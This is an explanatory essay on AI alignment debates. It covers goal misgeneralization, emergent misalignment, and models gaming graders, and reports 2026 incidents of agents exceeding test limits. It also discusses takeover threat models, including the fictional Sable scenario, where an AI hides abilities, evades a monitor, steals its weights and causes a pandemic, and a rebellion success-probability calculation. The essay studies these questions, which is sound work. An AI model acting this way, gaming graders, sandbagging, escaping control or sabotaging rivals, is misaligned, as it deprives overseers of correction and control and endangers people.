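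Judging is generally easier than doing. Someone can check whether a number opens a four-digit lock in one try, but needs about 5,000 tries on average to find the right number. Millidge thinks values are likewise easier to learn than abilities. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and far more people criticize outcomes than produce them. Reward models are often a small addition to a large language model, which suggests that learning to judge took little extra training. Human writing is full of talk about values, so a model learns about them with almost no extra training. A judge that is unsure can treat an unfamiliar outcome as bad and usually do little harm, whereas a planner has to explore to make progress.

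In his review of the dispute, Byrnes gives the example of a man who doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

Millidge's own caveats matter most when capabilities grow. He warns that a model trained hard against a weaker reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. If one in every 1,000 answers is harmful but gets top marks from the reward model, a model that writes a single answer will almost never produce one of these, but a model that writes 1,000 and keeps the best-rated one has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. The same reward model is therefore much less reliable when the search is more powerful.

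Direct tests of reward models have also been less encouraging than Millidge's remark suggests. Researchers tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts and found that the models didn't learn by default to judge whether an answer followed the instructions. Instead, they favoured answers that sounded like typical internet text. Methods that read the models' internal workings generalized better but still often failed.

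### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The usual answer to Millidge is that an AI may understand human wishes perfectly without being motivated by them. His argument is strongest for a system that has a built-in judge and picks the plan the judge rates highest, because the judge's ratings then decide what the system does. Companies that train chatbots with reward models use the reward model only during training. The chatbot then runs without it, so whatever motives it acquired in training have to generalize.

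*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post from the AI company Goodfire, gives a reason to expect those motives to be slightly wrong even in training. Yudkowsky argued that many goals can produce the same loss, and the post suggests that the intended goal may produce a higher loss than some others. An AI with something like human empathy might stop in the middle of ten million calculus problems to wonder whether this was the best use of its time. It would also tell graders things they didn't want to hear. An AI with some odder motive, content to keep solving problems and flatter graders, would score a little better, so gradient descent would favour it.

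A system that keeps learning after training has reason to correct its false beliefs but not its goals, and the post describes the same difference in people. People who panic in exams learn to control their nerves because they want to pass. They don't make a similar effort when sex no longer reliably leads to children, because that never bothered them.

An AI could, however, want to hold the values its trainers meant it to have, and would then look for its own flaws and treat them as errors. The Goodfire post accepts this but adds that developers must first instill that desire cleanly enough for it to outweigh the AI's other desires. How cleanly is an empirical question, and Millidge's reasons for optimism are more relevant to it than the post acknowledges. If a model already understands in detail what its trainers meant, training only has to make the model pursue it.

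### How good the motives have to be

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, tried to clarify the disagreement in a long written exchange with Soares. He published a summary that both men revised, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Soares expected that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would, by default, teach it to seek power and avoid being switched off, and that the AI would not internalize its training to accept correction. Karnofsky thought this possible but much less likely, at least under some ways of training. Their disagreement depended largely on how much open-ended planning and self-questioning such research requires.

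Later events have only partly tested this. By 2026, companies were using agents for much of their ordinary research, mostly within limits that people set. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at the kind of open-ended question Soares had in mind, so he could fairly say that the dangerous research had not begun.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, took up the same question in a 2025 essay that answers Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He accepts that an AI can know what honesty is without caring about it. But he argues that natural selection could not have made people want inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently, whereas a language model learns what "honest" and "harmless" mean before developers begin to shape its behaviour. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that the model's motives will be built from those concepts.

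Carlsmith also doubts that an AI's motives must be human. If developers meant to hand an AI the whole future, small flaws in its values could ruin it. But he wants AIs that follow instructions safely, which mainly need to refuse to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses.

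Carlsmith breaks an AI's decision about rebelling into a few parts: how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the means, how much it fears failing, and how content it is with its other options. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10, a failed attempt would cost it 40, and it dislikes the act itself enough to subtract 2. If it is indifferent to everything else, the attempt is worth making only when the chance of success exceeds 84 percent:

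10 × 0.84 − 40 × 0.16 − 2 = 0

With the same motives, the AI stays obedient if a takeover has a 50 percent chance of success and rebels if the chance is 99 percent. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that success would be nearly certain, so that even slight ambition would be enough to make an AI rebel. He thinks this is wrong for AIs of moderate ability working under real restrictions. The calculation also shows why he worries about later AIs, since restrictions that keep one generation's chance of success at 50 percent may not do the same for the next.

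Carlsmith also concedes that an AI pursuing a goal will look for ways around any rule that blocks it. An AI that won't lie, for example, may find a way to reach the same goal without lying. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. He hopes that somewhat weaker AIs will safely do enough alignment research to make this unnecessary.

### Agents that ran past the coin

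Experiments began with game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped skilfully, but they ran past the coin and went to the end. They kept their skill but pursued a goal that had only happened to match the intended one in training. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

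This is a simple version of what Soares predicts, though the agents were small networks that had learned nothing outside the game. The fix worked because the researchers knew which two goals the agents might have confused.

Language models have also confused goals, though less obviously. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of 6,000 examples, in which requests for code were answered with code that contained security holes the user wasn't told about. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less often on a broader set of questions.

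Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the deceit apparently caused the effect, not the code. The model seems to have learned something like "I am the sort of assistant that harms people." Yudkowsky wrote on X that he would not have predicted the result, and called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that good qualities were becoming entangled with one another inside the model.

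If good behaviours are linked, developers may be able to teach all of them by teaching some, but one bad batch of data may also spoil them all. The effect appears to be stronger in more capable models, since GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at a substantially higher rate than GPT-4o after the same training. The later version of the study in *Nature* reports rates as high as 50 percent.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) studied why the damage spreads. They could make a model bad in just one subject, but only by adding a penalty for any change in its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training made the model broadly bad, and this general change had a lower loss and was harder to disturb.

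OpenAI has since reported the reverse. It added a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, to a model's ordinary training. The model did better on more than 80 percent of tests outside its training, including tests for deception, than a model trained with the same amount of computing power but without this data. Even when all the added data came from health questions, behaviour improved in unrelated fields. The model was also harder to turn towards harmful behaviour afterwards. These results support Millidge and Carlsmith and are hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment can only be shallow. But the tests covered tasks of ordinary difficulty, and OpenAI says it has not yet isolated the cause of the added resistance.

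OpenAI also found that a model had learned to satisfy a grader instead of the user. Late in training aimed at capabilities, its researchers asked the model for a random odd number. The input also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such tests can miss this behaviour because a model may suspect that the hint about the grader is a trick.

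Researchers have some means of looking inside a model when its answers are not informative. Qureshi, summarizing work by Owain Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 study, describes internal patterns for traits such as flattery or malice that researchers can monitor and adjust. The same work found that a model can pass unwanted traits to another model that learns from its output, even after developers have removed everything that looks harmful from that output. This matters more as companies use models to train their successors.

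### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated independently and published its account in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

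Some of this resembles a sharp left turn. The agents acted together, at a scale no one had planned for, and controls that OpenAI had relied on failed. But their motive was familiar. They wanted to know how a program would score them, much like the model that answered 4. They were also in the middle of a hacking test, so their failure was not stopping where they should have, which is weaker evidence about whether they would have attacked anyone unprompted. The incident fits Carlsmith's observation that models caught behaving badly have mostly pursued goals that people can recognize, such as finishing the task.

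Models can get round their limits more often without any change in alignment. Suppose a model tries to get round its limits in 200 of 10,000 tasks and succeeds twice. If a later model tries just as often but succeeds half the time, there will be 100 successes. Someone who counted only the successes would see a fiftyfold increase and might conclude that the new model was much less aligned.

In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was given in internal tests. This is the more troubling case for Pope, who expected alignment techniques to carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI had every reason to apply what it had learned from the summer, and its newer model still failed. But OpenAI found the fault in time to hold the model back, a chance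 people do not get in Soares's account.

Automated research may also help with the repairs. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If AI systems get better at fixing faults as quickly as they get better at exploiting them, growing ability does not by itself favour exploitation or repair. But mitigating a failure does not necessarily remove it, and researchers can only target failures that someone has already found.

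The evidence so far fits ordinary training faults that do more damage as models become more capable. Weaker models already had faults of this kind, and no one has shown that a set of working safeguards failed together when a model crossed some level of capability. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment learn from every bad incident and ignore the good behaviour in between. Counting both lowers the odds of Soares's version somewhat, since many capable models have behaved well in situations unlike their training.

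The evidence from today's models only somewhat lowers the odds that alignment will fail as capabilities grow, because it comes from situations where people can still check what a model does by reading the record of its actions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes this point, and adds that the cases of misalignment found so far were easy to spot, often because the model wrote down its bad reasoning. Developers who train away such misalignment may end up with a well-behaved model, or with one that still reasons badly but no longer writes it down.

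## Whether a threshold alone would give one AI decisive power

An AI that escaped its developers' control would still have to overpower everyone else, including people with AIs of their own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the lead it would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough "to achieve complete world domination". A project can have such a lead and not use it. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had one for some years after 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union, but the government did neither. Bostrom doubts that an AI would hold back for the same reasons. People usually refuse a gamble that could lose them everything, but an AI's goals might lead it to accept one.

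### How self-improvement put one project ahead

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends mostly on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. At speeds in between, self-improvement favours a single winner because it makes the last part of takeoff the fastest. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, a rival six months behind is still three months from having an AI that does most of this work.

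The equation in which ability grows at a rate proportional to its own 1.5 power has the same effect. In the table, two projects follow this equation from ability 1, one starting seven weeks after the other.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's ability | Rival's ability | Leader's ability ÷ rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 73 | 5.5 |
| 1.99 | 40,000 | 190 | about 210 |

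The rival falls too far behind to catch up, even though it makes no mistakes. With an exponent of 1, growth would be exponential and the leader would stay 14 percent ahead.

Soares removed recursive self-improvement from the argument, so the argument needs another reason why rivals would stay behind. In 2008, Hanson had doubted that even a self-improving project could outgrow the rest of the world.

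### Precedents for a sudden winner

When people object that rivals will have slightly weaker AIs, Soares points to how far humans surpassed other animals. He knows critics dispute the comparison, but he declines to argue further and says that people who don't believe in the hard problem will certainly fail to tackle it. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but not to expect nearly equal rivals to lose.

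Neanderthals are a closer precedent than chimpanzees because their brains were about as large as those of *Homo sapiens*, and they still disappeared. This suggests that a small difference between rivals can end in total defeat, although the Neanderthals' decline took thousands of years and archaeologists still argue about its cause.

Readers of Bostrom's book discussed a faster case in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group. One noted that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others answered that the Spaniards had taken the rulers hostage, brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and gained many local rebels as allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of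 them and somehow in charge at the end. This weakens the assumption that a single AI must be stronger than everyone else combined to take over, since it could use some of its opponents against the others.

A general AI would also have advantages that no human conqueror had. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) lists the ones they rely on. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons, so a machine might think thousands of times as fast as a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and store far more information than a person can.

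These advantages explain how an AI could beat people, but rival AIs would have them too. Suppose the leader runs 200,000 copies of its AI, each 1.3 times as productive as a copy of any rival's. Four rivals with 200,000 copies each would together get about three times as much done as the leader. Speed and copying help one AI against the others only if it has far more chips or does much more with each.

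Crossing a threshold could give an AI many skills at once. An AI that is excellent at hacking but poor at biology and persuasion needs people for the rest of its plan, and any of them might report it. If it becomes excellent at all three within weeks, it can carry out the whole plan before anyone has studied its abilities. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that one company might find the missing piece and its AI would then "separate from the pack", as humanity did from other animals.

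A missing piece could help the companies behind the leader as much as the leader itself. If several companies have similar models that all lack it, the second company to find it would make the same jump in ability as the first.

### The Sable scenario

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes three chapters to a fictional takeover by Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. Sable has long-term memory and performs better when it runs on more machines at once. Galvanic trained it partly with a new method, so nobody knew in advance what it could do. AI in Context, which made a 40-minute video version, quotes many of the book's details in its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

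Galvanic sets Sable to work on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 graphics chips. Sable thinks mostly in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of words. It produces more than a trillion of them, and a person would need about 14,000 years to think that many words. Sable works out new ways of thinking, and its thoughts end up in something like a different language. One of Galvanic's safeguards, which worked on earlier models, should raise an alarm at this point but doesn't. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but it solves only a few lesser problems to avoid attention. It also phrases its thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen the ones it wants to keep.

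Sable later steals its own weights and gets the use of 2,000 chips through theft, fraud or blackmail. It considers recursive self-improvement but faces the same problem as its makers. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, further gradient descent would change Sable's goals, and Sable isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand while preserving them. So it postpones self-improvement, breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model about to go on sale, with weights of its own design. Copies of Sable-mini quietly gather resources for two months. Sable also builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine, and it starts a pandemic. It makes itself a true superintelligence only after that.

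Max Harms says in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately limited Sable's self-improvement to show that their argument doesn't need it. Sable's advantage comes from crossing a threshold instead. Within one training run and one long session, it gains abilities that Galvanic didn't expect and a way of thinking that Galvanic's safeguard can't detect, so nobody learns from a slightly weaker Sable first.

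The threshold doesn't explain why nobody stops Sable over the following months. Kraus complains that the rest of the world hardly reacts. Galvanic does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. He thinks this would be unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AIs that capable. Obvious precautions would include using a cheap AI to read Sable's outputs and emails, and securing Galvanic's weights better.

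The story also involves some self-improvement, since Sable influences its own training and designs Sable-mini's weights. The makers of the video version wanted a Sable closer to existing models, so they dropped the new way of thinking and the single mind spread over 200,000 chips. Without that breakthrough, their version relies more on self-improvement, and its Sable is a collection of separate copies that fine-tunes its own weights.

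### Kokotajlo's slow route to decisive power

Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could gain a decisive advantage without any sudden jump in capability. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of around 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give as large an advantage as a thirty-year lead did then.

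A company could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It wouldn't need to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo also expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because those depend on people. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

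He later withdrew a central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field finds 10 ideas a year and the leading company has 30 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, rivals can find 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company now needs 300 secret ideas. If it makes one tenth of the field's discoveries, it adds 10 secret ideas a year and needs 27 years to reach 300, even if its rivals keep nothing secret.

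Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones, and imagined a company, already taken over by its own AIs, capturing the US government through lobbying and activism. Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead of others to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

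The calculation treats every idea as equally valuable, which would be wrong if there were a threshold. If one of the company's 30 secret ideas is the one needed to cross the threshold, the company doesn't need the other 270. But it would lose most of its lead as soon as a rival found that idea.

### Seven weeks ahead

AI developers now have only short leads over one another. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best. In Bostrom's list of six military and space technologies, the gap between the Soviet Union and the United States ranged from one month to five years.

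A lead in time becomes a lead in ability through the doubling time:

leader's ability ÷ rival's ability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks AIs can do doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace in METR's measurements, a company with a seven-week lead has an AI that can do tasks about 1.3 times as long as its rival's can. That is a commercial advantage, but it's hard to see how the company could use it to take over the world.

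Suppose the leader has just crossed a threshold that the rival will reach in seven weeks. Crossing it might multiply the leader's ability by 100 at once, after which ability again doubles every four months. Or it might cause no immediate jump but let ability double every week from then on. The table shows the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's.

| What crossing the threshold does | Just before the rival crosses | After the rival has crossed |
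|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Multiplies ability by 100 once | about 130 | 1.3 |
| Shortens the doubling time to one week | about 130 | about 130 |

At the end of the seventh week, the last two rows look the same. But the advantage from the one-time jump lasts only until the rival makes the same jump. In the last row, both systems double every week and the gap never closes. Against a rival four months behind, the one-time jump would put the leader ahead by a factor of 200 for those four months and by a factor of 2 afterward. Weekly doubling would put it ahead by a factor of about 170,000 permanently.

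Soares's comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests a large difference in ability, which by itself is consistent with a one-time jump. For the leading AI to keep its lead permanently, its growth must also stay faster after it crosses the threshold. That could happen if what the AI had already learned helped it learn faster, or if it sped up its developers' research. The feedback that Soares set aside would then be necessary for lasting dominance, though not for the jump to come as a surprise.

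A temporary advantage could still be enough if the leader used it in time. Sable's copies spend two months gathering resources, slightly longer than the median lead, so an AI that followed Sable's plan in a world like 2026's would probably have a rival before it was ready. It would do better to attack the followers first. Sabotaging the training runs of three or four companies might take only days, and each week of delay would add to the lead. Bostrom mentions that a leader far enough ahead might attempt sabotage. Whether it would work depends on how well the followers protect their computers and whether they notice the attack.

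The followers may also act against the leader before its lead becomes an advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a case in which China expects to reach superintelligence three months after the United States. China might prefer a dramatic step, perhaps a missile strike on American data centres, to accepting defeat.

Half of the leaders held first place for longer than the median, and a single long lead at the wrong moment would be enough to give one AI decisive power. The index also covers only released models. If one company releases a model at once while another keeps an equally good one private for four months, the second company is four months further along than the index shows.

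How long one AI would be alone past the threshold depends on what it takes to cross it. If it takes a larger training run, competitors will cross when their own runs reach that size. If it takes a secret method, they will cross when they discover or steal the method. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security staff at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated their companies already. Thieves who took the weights could end the leader's advantage in a day. But they would be running a copy of the same AI with the same motives, so the theft would restore the balance between countries without providing an independent check on the AI.

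### Several AIs past the threshold

Christiano expects rivals to prevent any one system from dominating. In the 2014 discussion, he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to lose theirs to it. But he allowed that if AI research abruptly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90 percent.

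*Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives one reader's version of Christiano's argument that the runners-up will have AIs almost as capable as the leader's and can fight back fairly effectively. The argument holds if there is no threshold. If crossing a threshold gives a one-time jump, the argument holds only once the rival has crossed too. If crossing shortens the doubling time to a week, the argument fails even after the rival crosses, because the gap never closes. Millidge (2026) also expects several AIs of comparable power. He thinks returns to additional intelligence diminish, hardware limits growth, and the gaps between developers are too narrow for self-improvement to put one of them out of reach before the others catch up. He also expects weaker agents to form coalitions against a strong one, as states do.

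Collier makes the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She says that even supporters of *AI 2027*, which she calls a relatively extreme view, expect several competing AIs to grow more capable and more power-seeking over several years, giving people many chances to catch them. She thinks the proposal to monitor privately owned chips assumes a single superintelligence that no other system could monitor or counter. Harms replies that the competition in *AI 2027* mainly makes matters worse, because racing companies are less willing to stop. He also denies that a fast takeoff requires a single winner. The book says its story could have had thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed.

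How much a second AI would help people depends on whether it does what its developers want. If it does, it can watch the first AI, defend computers against it and warn people. If it doesn't, it might fight the first AI, with people caught in between, or make a deal with it. In the online material that Kraus discusses, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans wouldn't know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them on humanity's side. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent most collusion.

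There may also be far fewer independent AIs than agents. Kraus imagines billions of competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears. But Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds decide almost everything. Copies of one model share its faults, so a million copies of a misaligned AI would provide no more protection than one. To check the first AI past the threshold, developers would need a second, separately trained AI, and they would need to know before the second one crossed whether it would still side with them.
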